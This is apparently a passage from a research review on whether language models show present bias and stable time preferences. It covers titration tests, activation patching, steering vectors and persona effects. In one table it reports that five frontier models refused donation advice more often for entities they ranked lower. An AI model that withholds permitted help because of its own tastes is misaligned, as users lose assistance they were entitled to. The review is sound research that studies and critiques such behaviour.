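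The researchers then measured patience more finely by titration, varying the later payment up to 20 times the immediate one. If a model's choice switches when the later payment is B, the immediate payment is A and the delay is t days, then k = (B/A − 1)/t. Qwen3-4B had a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076. The questionnaire had made the model look about five times as patient as people, but the median from titration made it look slightly less patient than people.

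In many cases, the researchers found no amount at which the model switched, especially when it reasoned before answering.

| Model and persona | k from the questionnaire | Questions with a switching point, no reasoning | Questions with a switching point, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no persona | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 10 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | 24 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
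| Qwen3-8B, no persona | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | 9 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Reasoning made Qwen3-4B less patient. It repeated stock phrases about liquidity and immediate needs, and chose 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week, which implies a k above 2.7 per day, more than a thousand times the questionnaire's estimate. Yet its mean k fell from 0.076 to 0.043 with reasoning, which would suggest more patience. The mean includes only the ten questions with a switching point, so it leaves out those where the model refused every offer.

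Reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B. When playing a heroin user, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, and wrote that delaying gratification might help its recovery. It also chose to wait 117 days for 54 dollars when it could have had 54 dollars at once. A missing switching point for this model may mean that it always waited, so its counts in the table are harder to interpret than those for Qwen3-4B.

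The reasoning did not always match the choice. Qwen3-4B, given the persona of a heroin user, wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose $280 later. On another question, its reasoning favored taking $47 today in nearly the same words whether the later payment was $924 or $925, but it chose the $47 in the first case and the later payment in the second.

The researchers describe the smaller model's impatience as present bias, but without a front-end delay the questions can't separate it from steady impatience.

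### Finding the layers that carry the choice

The internal experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning step. It has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately.

The main method was activation patching, which identifies the parts of a network that carry a difference between two prompts. The researchers ran the model on a "clean" prompt and a "corrupted" one and stored its activations. They then ran one of the prompts again, replaced the output of one component with the value from the other run, and measured how far the answer moved. Let y be the model's score for one option minus its score for the other. Putting a clean value into the corrupted run measures

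recovery = (y_patched − y_corrupted) / (y_clean − y_corrupted),

and putting a corrupted value into the clean run measures

disruption = (y_clean − y_patched) / (y_clean − y_corrupted).

If y is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and patching a component into the clean run lowers y to 1, the disruption is 3/6, or 0.5.

The prompts asked the head of a household to choose between two investments, such as 20,000 dollars in 6 months or 500,000 dollars in 10 years. Many also told the model to choose the better option for a given time horizon, from seconds to centuries. Across 71 pairs of prompts, the attention part of layer 24 mattered most, with a disruption of about 0.56. The attention part of layer 21 and the MLPs of layers 31 and 35 followed, with scores between 0.24 and 0.31. For the two attention parts, disruption was much higher than recovery, meaning that corrupting either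 one did a lot of damage but restoring it alone did not repair the answer. This is probably because other layers carry some of the same information.

In 57 of the 71 pairs, both prompts stated a time horizon, so the scores mostly reflect how the model handles a stated time horizon rather than how it discounts the future. Only ten pairs had no time horizon in either prompt. In those, the MLPs had little effect and the attention effect was concentrated in layers 21 and 22, but the sample is small.

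Three other methods also pointed to parts of layers 17 to 35, about half of the network. One was a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from the activations whether the model was reading a short-term or a long-term answer. It was right 99.2% of the time at layer 26, but it was already right about 80% of the time at layer 0, so the wording alone was often enough to distinguish the two kinds of answer.

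The researchers also tracked the activations from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply. At first, the activations ordered the prompts by time horizon, from short to long, but did not separate them by the option the model would choose. Over the next few tokens, the attention components turned this graded signal into a clear division between the two choices.

These layers deal with more than time preference. The attention part of layer 24 also mattered when the model classified goals as short-term (cooking dinner) or long-term (becoming a top chef). In layers 19 to 31, a probe could detect with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained errors.

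The researchers repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Attention had its largest effect 60% to 70% of the way through each network, but the peak recovery fell from about 0.9 in the smallest models to 0.2–0.3 in the larger ones. The scores for the smallest models are unreliable because some of those models barely distinguished the two prompts, so the denominators of their scores were close to zero. If the trend is real, perhaps no single component of a large model has much control over the choice.

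### A deadline that one option can't meet

The researchers also tested whether the models' choices made sense. The options were $20,000 in 6 months or a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in 10 years. When the prompt asked for the greatest benefit within one, two or five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. They gave each of 30 models 960 prompts, varying the deadline, the amounts, the labels, the order of the options and the situation described.

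| Stated time horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| none | 96% | 99% | 94% | 88% |

The table shows how often four of the models chose the larger sum. For horizons of one to five years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose an option that could not pay out in time in 47% to 53% of cases. The model nearly always chose whichever option was listed first, so it was not guessing at random. When the researchers swapped the two options, it chose the same option in only 0% to 6% of cases. The size of the larger sum hardly mattered.

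Most of the small open models also failed. Only large commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, OpenAI's o3 and the Claude models, chose an option that met the deadline 95% to 100% of the time. The researchers argue that the Claude models follow a simple rule of taking the early payment for any horizon under 10 years. But the larger sum arrives after exactly 10 years, so a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point. The better evidence for a shortcut is that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not Claude Opus 4.7, began to choose by position at horizons of 20 and 50 years.

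The order of the options also affected Claude Haiku 4.5's choices when the prompt gave no deadline. It chose the larger sum every time when that option came second and 23% of the time when it came first, so its 62% average is a poor measure of its patience. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the larger sum at least 92% of the time in either order, but it had no stable default when the prompt gave a deadline of one to five years.

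Of the four models in the table, only GPT-5.4 made choices that depended strongly on the size of the later payment when there was no deadline. It chose the later payment 62.5% of the time when it was 100,000 dollars, a yearly return of about 18%, and every time when it was 300,000 dollars, a return of 33%. These answers fit a yearly discount rate a little below 18%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 waited in at least 93.8% of cases at every amount, so we can conclude only that its rate, if it has one, is below 18%.

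### Pushing activations towards the long term

To steer the model, the researchers added a vector to its activations while it was producing an answer:

h ← h + αv.

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. The researchers took v from the probe at layer 26, which they had trained on pairs of answers such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development". A positive α should push the model towards long-term answers, and a negative α towards short-term ones.

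The measure of the effect, S, is the average difference in log probability between the long-term and short-term answers on 20 questions. Without steering, S was 0.17, which means odds of about 1.2 to 1 in favour of the long-term answer. Steering with α = 50 at layer 22 raised S to 1.39 and the odds to about 4 to 1, a 3.4-fold increase. If a model could give only these two answers, its probability of giving the long-term one would rise from 54% to 80%.

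Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, although the probe was most accurate at layer 26. The model's choice may already be mostly determined by layer 26, so steering there would come too late to affect the answer much.

The researchers also tested steering on 13 open questions, such as what a team facing a major organizational challenge should focus on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from −10 for very short-term to +10 for very long-term. At layer 19 with a strength of 50, steering toward the long term raised the average rating by 2.3 points, and steering toward the short term lowered it by 5.7. Long-term steering made the answers discuss resilience and redesign more, while short-term steering made them discuss urgency more. At a strength of 60, the text became incoherent.

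The researchers steered only one small model, gave it only single-turn prompts, and did not check the ratings against human judgement. Neither test measured a discount rate, so the vector may change how strategic an answer sounds without changing how the model weighs $20,000 in 6 months against $500,000 in 10 years.

### A risk direction that also moves patience

Steering a model along a direction in its activations may change more than the trait researchers chose the direction for. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), Leng and Nguyen used prompts that drew out cautious or risk-seeking answers to find a single direction that ordered several models' choices between lotteries. Steering towards risk-seeking lowered a model's discount rate, making it more patient, and steering towards risk aversion raised it. In people, by contrast, the more risk-averse tend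 to be more patient. Steering had only a weak effect on how selfishly models divided money, and this effect varied between models.

The link between risk and patience could arise even if a model has no representation of time preference. Suppose a model assigns a later payment an 80% chance of arriving and must choose between 100 dollars now and 150 later. A risk-neutral model values the later payment at 0.8 × 150 = 120 dollars and waits. A risk-averse model that values money by its square root compares 10 with 0.8 × 12.25 = 9.8 and takes the 100. Both models assign the same probability to the later payment, but a researcher who assumed that value rises in proportion to money would infer a higher discount rate for the risk-averse model.

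If the models work this way, pushing them towards caution would make delayed payments less attractive because those payments seem uncertain. This could also explain why DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini became less patient when told in the disaster prompt that the future was highly uncertain. A researcher could check by stating that both payments are guaranteed and testing whether the risk direction still changes the discount rate.

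### What location and steering reveal about stability

Activation patching can identify where in a network the choice between two options forms, but the location is weak evidence of whether the choice is stable. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 used overlapping layers whether or not the prompt gave a deadline. Its choices were stable without a deadline, but when there was one, they depended on the order of the options. Although its activations encoded time horizons in order from seconds to centuries, the model still chose payments that would arrive too late.

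Steering experiments also leave open whether a model's preference is stable, because even a stable preference can change when someone intervenes on the system that produces it. Disrupting activity in people's prefrontal cortex has changed their choices between earlier and later rewards, and few would conclude that those people had no preferences beforehand. Steering does show that the steering direction affects the model's output. To show that it affects time preference in particular, an experimenter would need to compare its effects across different delays.

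Suppose a vector halves a model's k from 0.1 to 0.05 per month. Under the noise rule that Goli and Singh used, with μ = 0.25, the log odds of waiting for a payment in t months rather than taking one now would rise by

4 × ln[(1 + 0.1t)/(1 + 0.05t)].

A vector that only made the model favour whichever answer sounded more long-term might raise the log odds by the same amount (such as the 1.22 in the steering experiment) at every delay.

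| Delay | Rise in log odds if k halves | Rise if the vector adds a constant bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.19 | 1.22 |
| 6 months | 0.83 | 1.22 |
| 24 months | 1.74 | 1.22 |

Offering the same amount on two dates is a simpler check. A change in the discount rate k can't make a model wait when waiting brings no extra money, but a bias towards the later option can. When Qwen3-8B played a heroin user, it chose to wait 117 days for the same 54 dollars, so the persona can't have changed its choices only through k.

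None of these experiments varied the date of the earlier payment while keeping the gap between payments fixed. The earlier payment was immediate in the Kirby questionnaire, one week away in the questions about cents, and six months away in the deadline test. The results therefore show changes in patience, but can't show whether a prompt or steering vector creates or removes present bias.

A change of prompt could cause a dynamic reversal in a model with no present bias. Suppose a model is instructed to be future-oriented and plans to wait for a larger reward, then reads a message describing a disaster before it has to choose. If it then takes the smaller reward, it may be responding to the news, so the reversal wouldn't prove that the model is time-inconsistent. A steering vector that stays on throughout the task would affect both the plan and the later choice, so it may be less likely to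 make them differ.

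## Whether a language model's present bias is a preference or an imitation

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models released between 2022 and 2024 a textbook test of present bias. The models chose between 100 dollars today and 110 tomorrow, and then between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 in 31. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the classic human pattern in all 100 runs, choosing the 100 dollars today but the 110 in 31 days. Llama 3 70B did so in 93 runs. GPT-4's two choices were consistent with each other in all 100.

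Both questions came in one prompt, so this is a static reversal. It is still the clearest example of what needs explaining, because four different processes could produce it.

### Four ways to reach the same answer

The model may have a stable preference, weighting rewards as a quasi-hyperbolic discounter does. A β of 0.9 would be enough to produce the reversal, as in the example of the stranger's offer.

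The model may be imitating people by reproducing what they choose, or what writers report that they choose. The question comes from an example in the 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, and writing on behavioural economics often gives the expected answer alongside such examples. A model could also imitate people without having memorised the question, because it might have read enough about money, temptation and regret to predict how people would answer a new one.

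A financial calculation can explain the reversal if it accounts for risk, but not if it accounts only for interest. At an interest rate of 5% a year, tomorrow's 110 dollars are worth 109.99 today, so the model would wait in both choices. Suppose instead that the model assumes a payment today is certain and any later payment has a 90% chance of arriving. Tomorrow's 110 dollars are then worth 99, so the model takes the 100 today. The two distant payments are worth 90 and 99, so it waits. The 90% chance of payment plays exactly the role of β.

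A model's choices may be an artefact of order or format, reflecting the position of an option, its label or the layout of the prompt. In this test the earlier payment was option A in both questions, so a habit of choosing A would make a model look consistent. Position can't explain why three models switched, but it might explain GPT-4's answers. Format could still cause a switch if presenting two contrasting scenarios in one prompt invites different answers.

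The explanations come apart when an experimenter changes the test.

| Change to the test | Stable preference | Imitation | Calculation | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New amounts or units | same discount function after conversion | human-like where text is a good guide to people | same assumed rate and risk | no regular pattern |
| Reworded question | same choice | changes where people's answers would | changes if the wording alters the rate or the risk | changes with order, labels or layout |
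| Persona | affects role-play but not the model's default | shifts towards the character | changes if the character faces other rates or risks | no regular pattern |
| Real consequences | same choice when the model has to act | follows what people write about such situations | best action at the assumed rate | same habit |
| Repeated choices | same point of indifference | the typical answer, or a spread like a population's | same answer, apart from slips | same position, whichever payment is there |

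More than one explanation can be true of the same model. It could have a genuine but weak preference that the order of the options overrides when they are close in value.

### More human-like with each generation

If present bias comes from imitation, one might expect models that predict text better to resemble people more. Bini and colleagues compared 12 models, with a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model answered six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, each 100 times.

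On the preference questions, the large recent models gave the most common human answer 27 percentage points more often than the older models. They gave it 22 points more often than the smaller recent models, but this difference was not statistically significant. On questions about beliefs, such as how to combine a description with a base rate, the newer and larger models were more accurate and answered less like people.

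This is only indirect evidence about time preferences, because the estimates pool six preference questions and five of them concern gambles, unknown odds or the framing of a shop discount. The researchers also clustered their standard errors by question, which is unreliable with so few clusters.

The pattern also fits the view that larger models have more definite preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues based partly on their finding that hyperbolic discounting describes larger models better. A growing resemblance to people is consistent with both the preference and imitation accounts.

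The models' answers are also nearly uniform, which is more informative. Bini and colleagues call an answer human-like if it matches the majority's, but people in real groups give different answers. In Halevy's experiment, 66 of the 117 students were stationary, so a faithful imitation of those students would reverse less than half the time. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed every time. The two experiments used different sums and gaps, so the comparison is rough, but the models' answers look more like the textbook account of people than like answers from a sample of people.

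### Questions that nobody had answered in print

To tell whether a model is recalling human answers or has a more general ability to predict people, an experimenter needs questions whose human answers are unpublished. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used such questions in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, but not about dated payments.

Researchers wrote 28 template life stories and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. Americans recruited online read pairs of these stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. Before the human results were public, the researchers gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and prompted it to choose as a person would.

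Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22 between their choices. GPT-5.4's choice had a correlation of 0.33 with a person's when it answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first, so it predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

A predictor can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, without sharing anyone's preferences. Suppose 80% of people would choose the first of two lives. Two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), but a predictor that always names the majority's choice agrees with a random person 80% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 followed the majority's true preference in 86% to 92% of pairs, although the uncertainty range includes 100%.

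GPT-5.4 also came close to people on some of the trade-offs. When it answered directly, the value it placed on a longer life or an easier job, measured in income, was within 50% of the human value. When it reasoned first, the gap was 50% to 150%. Reasoning improved its predictions of which story people would choose but worsened its estimates of how much income they would give up. A discount rate is also a trade-off between quantities, so reasoning may move a model's measured patience away from the human figure even while its individual choices look sensible.

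These results are strong evidence that a model can generalise from text to human preferences, and so that imitation needn't be recall. They aren't evidence about GPT-5.4's own preferences, because it was prompted to stand in for a person. Abdel Haq and colleagues' "revelation conjecture" is only that a suitably prompted model's choices carry statistical information about people's choices, regardless of what the model understands.

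Choosing between the life stories also doesn't involve choosing between an early reward and a late one. Living longer is different from receiving the same good later, and the researchers asked for only one choice per pair, without varying the timing. The model might predict how people value longevity but still misjudge how they respond to immediate rewards.

Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that writing may sometimes be a better guide to what people value than their behaviour, which temptation and present bias distort. Memoirs, obituaries and advice columns record considered judgements, often made long after the temptation had passed. A model that imitated such texts could be more patient than the people who wrote them, but one that imitated articles about behavioural economics would show the preference reversals they describe when given similar choices.

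A direct test for present bias would keep the structure of the textbook question but change the amounts and units. A model with β = 0.9 should treat 370 dollars today against 407 tomorrow exactly as it treats 100 against 110, and its preferences should reverse in the same way with units that people rarely discuss, such as hours of computing time. Bini and colleagues used only one pair of amounts. GPT-4 discounts tokens and dollars at different rates, which is evidence against a single discount function, but those rates measure steady impatience, not present bias.

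### Position, labels and irrelevant options

The most thorough check of consistency covers risk but not time. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and made them answer with a single token, "A" or "B".

A language model gives each possible token a score u, then samples tokens with probability proportional to e^(u/τ), where the temperature τ controls randomness. Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is identical to a standard economic model of choice, in which a person adds random noise to the utility of each option and takes the highest total. Researchers can see the scores of open models, so they can read something that behaves like utility directly instead of estimating it from choices.

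The result makes it easy to attribute a preference to a model on a single prompt, because any model that assigns probabilities to "A" and "B" has a utility function for that prompt, even if it responds only to the letter. Calling this a preference makes an empirical claim only if the same function accounts for choices across many prompts, so the researchers tested whether one function does.

| Requirement | Score across the 12 models (1 is perfect) |
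|---|---|
| Prefer a higher return with lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| No cycles among three portfolios | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Keep the same odds when a clearly worse third portfolio is added | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models ranked portfolios sensibly but responded strongly to features that should not matter. When both options were the same portfolio, Qwen3-14B chose one label more than 99.9% of the time. Before computing most of the other scores, the researchers canceled any bonus attached to a label by showing each pair in both orders and taking half the difference between the two log odds. A user who asks only once doesn't get this correction.

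Buchanan and Foster note that a bias between identical portfolios is harmless, since either choice leads to the same outcome. Such a bias matters a great deal in tests of present bias, because a reversal happens near indifference. For example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day, under the noise rule of Goli and Singh with μ = 0.25, has log odds of +0.35 of taking 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, and −0.27 when both payments are 30 days further off. If a bias toward option A adds 1 to its log odds, and the earlier payment is always A, the log odds become 1.35 and 0.73. The model is now more likely to take the earlier payment both times, so the reversal disappears from the data. Averaging over both orders of the options recovers the reversal.

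GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices well, but its order bias differed from theirs, so imitation and artefact can coexist in the same model. People in the life-story experiment slightly favoured whichever story came first. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it favoured the second story about five times as strongly as people favoured the first. When it reasoned before answering, it favoured the first story 1.7 times as strongly as people did.

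It is doubtful how far the good scores extend to choices about time. Buchanan and Foster measured risk attitudes using options described by only two numbers each, and Tak and colleagues found that models that chose coherently between gambles often did not do so when the options differed in date. The method is easier to extend than the findings. One could fit a single discount function to a model's log odds over many dated payments, with the options shown in both orders, and test whether it predicts the model's answers to new ones.

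### Characters and descriptions of human error

Personas and steering vectors can change a model's measured patience, as the previous section showed. Under the imitation account, this is expected because a model that learned from many kinds of people should answer differently when a prompt points to one of them. A defender of stable preferences can reply that an actor who plays a miser has not become one, and that a model's preferences should be judged by the choices it makes when nobody has assigned it a character.

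That default may be less sensitive to prompting than role-play suggests. When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility, the share of rational answers to the preference questions rose by only 4.3 percentage points. Telling them to act as ordinary retail investors lowered it by 3.9 points. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that models' value orientations stayed stable under a wide range of persona prompts.

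Another experiment by Bini and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. They gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on how people misjudge gambles and told them to act as rational investors and avoid these mistakes. Compared with the rational-investor instruction alone, rational answers to three questions about gambles fell by about 29 points, and human-like answers rose by about 20.

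Bini and colleagues suspect that too much information interfered. But a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, also a long addition, had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A plausible alternative is that describing a human bias makes biased answers more likely, much as a story about a greedy character makes greedy dialogue more likely. If so, a paragraph on hyperbolic discounting should increase preference reversals, even when it ends with a warning against them. Testing this would be cheap and would require a control text of the same length that leaves out the human pattern.

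To test whether the reversal is a calculation based on an assumed risk of non-payment, a prompt could state that both payments are guaranteed and already in the model's account, to be released on their dates. The reversal should disappear if it came from that assumed risk, but would remain if it came from a stable β of 0.9 or from imitating the textbook answer.

### Repeated choices

Answers that change from one run to the next are poor evidence of a preference, and language models do well by this standard. Abdel Haq and colleagues presented some pairs of life stories twice. People chose the same life 74% of the time when asked again four weeks later, which implies that they answered more or less at random in 30% of cases. GPT-5.4 repeated its choice about 92% of the time without reasoning and 94% with it.

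GPT-5.4 was standing in for a human throughout, so an imitation can be more repeatable than the behaviour it imitates. A habit of choosing by position would also raise the repeatability figure if the stories stayed in the same order. Consistent answers to an identical question therefore rule out noise and little else. A more demanding test varies the question but keeps the underlying choice the same. Qwen3-4B did poorly on a version of this test, since the questionnaire and the titration gave it very different discount rates.

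Abdel Haq and colleagues also tried to make GPT-5.4 imitate particular people. They gave it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added the person's answers to eight attitude questions, including one on time preferences. Neither version meaningfully improved its predictions. The model seems to have learned what a typical American would choose, but not how people's stated patience relates to their choices.

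### Whether stated preferences guide action

No experiment discussed so far gives a model anything to gain or lose, since the 100 dollars is never paid and a model has no bank account. A weaker but useful question is whether a model's stated preferences predict its behavior in another setting.

Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this with five frontier models from two unnamed companies. They asked each model which entity it preferred in every possible pair from a set of 72, and converted the answers into a ranking. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92. The researchers then looked for the same preferences in new conversations that didn't mention those preferences.

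| Behaviour | Relation to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing 100,000 dollars among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice | more refusals for less-preferred entities in all five |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, less accurate in one, no relation in two |
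| Multi-step tasks that require tools | no effect found |

Using separate conversations strengthens the design, because other studies often measure preferences and behaviour in one session, where the first answer can prime the second. But the advice results are less surprising than the correlations suggest, because advising a user to choose one of two entities is much like naming the one you prefer. The prompt also told the model that the decision was subjective, which the researchers acknowledge may have given it permission to follow its own taste.

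Other 2025 research that Slama and colleagues review has mixed results. Liu and colleagues put models in situations where values conflict and found that in open-ended evaluation the models shifted from protective values towards personal ones. A model's short structured answers can differ from what it favours when it has room to act. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most models had no unified preferences over trade-offs specific to AI systems.

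None of this work concerns time. If its findings carry over, a model that shows present bias when answering questions about money would probably also show it when giving financial advice, since the tasks are similar. There is less reason to expect the same model to abandon a long programming job for an early partial result. The marshmallow experiments are closer to that case, but the agents' choices mostly followed their assigned characters.

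The findings also don't separate preference from imitation. Slama and colleagues tested whether a model's ranking of charities affects its other behaviour, and found that it affects the advice the model gives. But a model that had learned which charities writers admire would also rank them consistently and recommend its favourites.

In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), Coletta and colleagues deliberately trained agents to imitate people. They used a language model as an implicit model of people to generate demonstrations of human behaviour, then trained separate agents to copy them. In one scenario, a version of the marshmallow experiment, the agents learned to act impatiently without being given a hyperbolic discount function. The researchers took agreement with earlier human studies as support for the method.

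A language model that only imitates people would also agree with them, so agreement can't show that the model or its copies are present-biased in any deeper sense. Changing the rewards would be more revealing. Suppose an agent has learned to eat one marshmallow now instead of waiting for two. If it has something like a discount function, it should wait when offered 50 marshmallows for the same delay, but if it has copied only the act of eating, it will still eat the one.

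### A disposition learned from text

Many people who call a model's present bias mere imitation reason that it came from human writing and so belongs to the writers. But people also learn their preferences from others. Strotz thought that people learn to plan consistently as they grow up, and we don't conclude that adults who save steadily are only imitating their parents. By the same reasoning, a disposition that a model learns from text is a preference if it is stable and guides the model's actions.

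The reply is right that where a bias came from doesn't settle whether it is a preference. Suppose an engineer trains one network to discount quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.9, and another network learns the same weights from novels. If the two make the same choices everywhere, it is hard to say why only the first would have a preference.

Showing that a language model's present bias is a preference takes more than consistent answers to one set of questions. The strongest version of the imitation account is a claim about how the model would answer in other circumstances. A model trained to predict text has learned to write as many characters, some patient and some impatient, and each of them may be stable. If the model is only simulating these characters, it has no single discount rate of its own.

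A defender of preferences can accept most of this and attribute the preference to the assistant, the character that developers train the model to play by default. That character takes part in nearly every real conversation, so its dispositions have practical effects even if the network underneath could play others. The question is then whether the assistant has a discount function that stays stable when the user changes the units, the wording and the order of the options. For risk, Buchanan and Foster's results suggest something close to this stability once the researcher corrects for position. The evidence on time is patchier. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini were patient when told to act as an AI, whereas GPT-4 was very impatient as a "survey participant", and that impatience may have belonged to the role rather than to the assistant.

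On the calculation account, a model works out the interest rate and takes the better deal. Such a model is stable and acts on its conclusion, but its choices reflect a belief about markets and an aim of getting the most money, so they change when the stated interest rate changes.

### What training after the imitation stage could change

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is the longest stage, and then train it further, usually by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Bini and colleagues conjecture that this later stage is partly why newer models answer preference questions more as people do. They didn't test this, and their comparison can't isolate this stage's effect because newer models also differ in size, data and design.

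One way to test the conjecture is to compare a model before and after the later stage. CogBench includes one such pair, the two versions of Llama 2 70B. The chat version was more patient, which doesn't fit neatly with the conjecture, though one pair of 2023 models can't settle the question. People who rate answers may reward prudent advice more than answers that copy their own impulses, in which case their feedback would make an assistant more patient.

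Developers can also train a model towards a chosen preference. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B for two levels of risk aversion. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the log odds that the target preference implied and adjusted the model's weights to reduce the squared difference between those log odds and the model's own. On new pairs, the model's measured risk aversion was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045, errors of about 13% and 1%. They say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their printed standard errors both fall just outside.

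Training also reduced the model's bias between identical portfolios, raising scores from 0.84 to about 0.99, so some artefacts can be removed. It did not reliably reduce sensitivity to a worse third option, which fell for one target and rose for the other.

The same technique would work on paper for time. To make a model discount exponentially, an engineer could set the target log odds of waiting g months for B dollars instead of taking A dollars to

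κ × ln(Bγ^g/A),

where κ sets how decisive the model is. A model that learned this formula exactly would never reverse. With an extra ln β added whenever the earlier payment is immediate, the same procedure would install present bias instead.

Training on long tasks could affect preference reversals even if no one intends it to. If a developer rewards an agent only for the final result, with no penalty for the number of steps, an agent that abandons its plan for a smaller early gain receives less reward, so training should make such lapses rarer. A penalty for each step, or a discount factor well below 1, would make stopping early more attractive, as in the reinforcement learning agents discussed earlier. Because the rewards don't depend on how the model answers questions about 100 dollars today, it could learn to act patiently in its work and still give the textbook reversal when asked.

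Buchanan and Foster tested the trained models only on portfolio questions in the format used in training. It is unknown, even for risk, whether an attitude instilled by training would persist in free-form reasoning, a different kind of decision or a task with many steps. For discounting, a suitable check would be to train a model on payments in dollars with the earlier date fixed, then test it on other units, other dates and a plan that it has to carry out.
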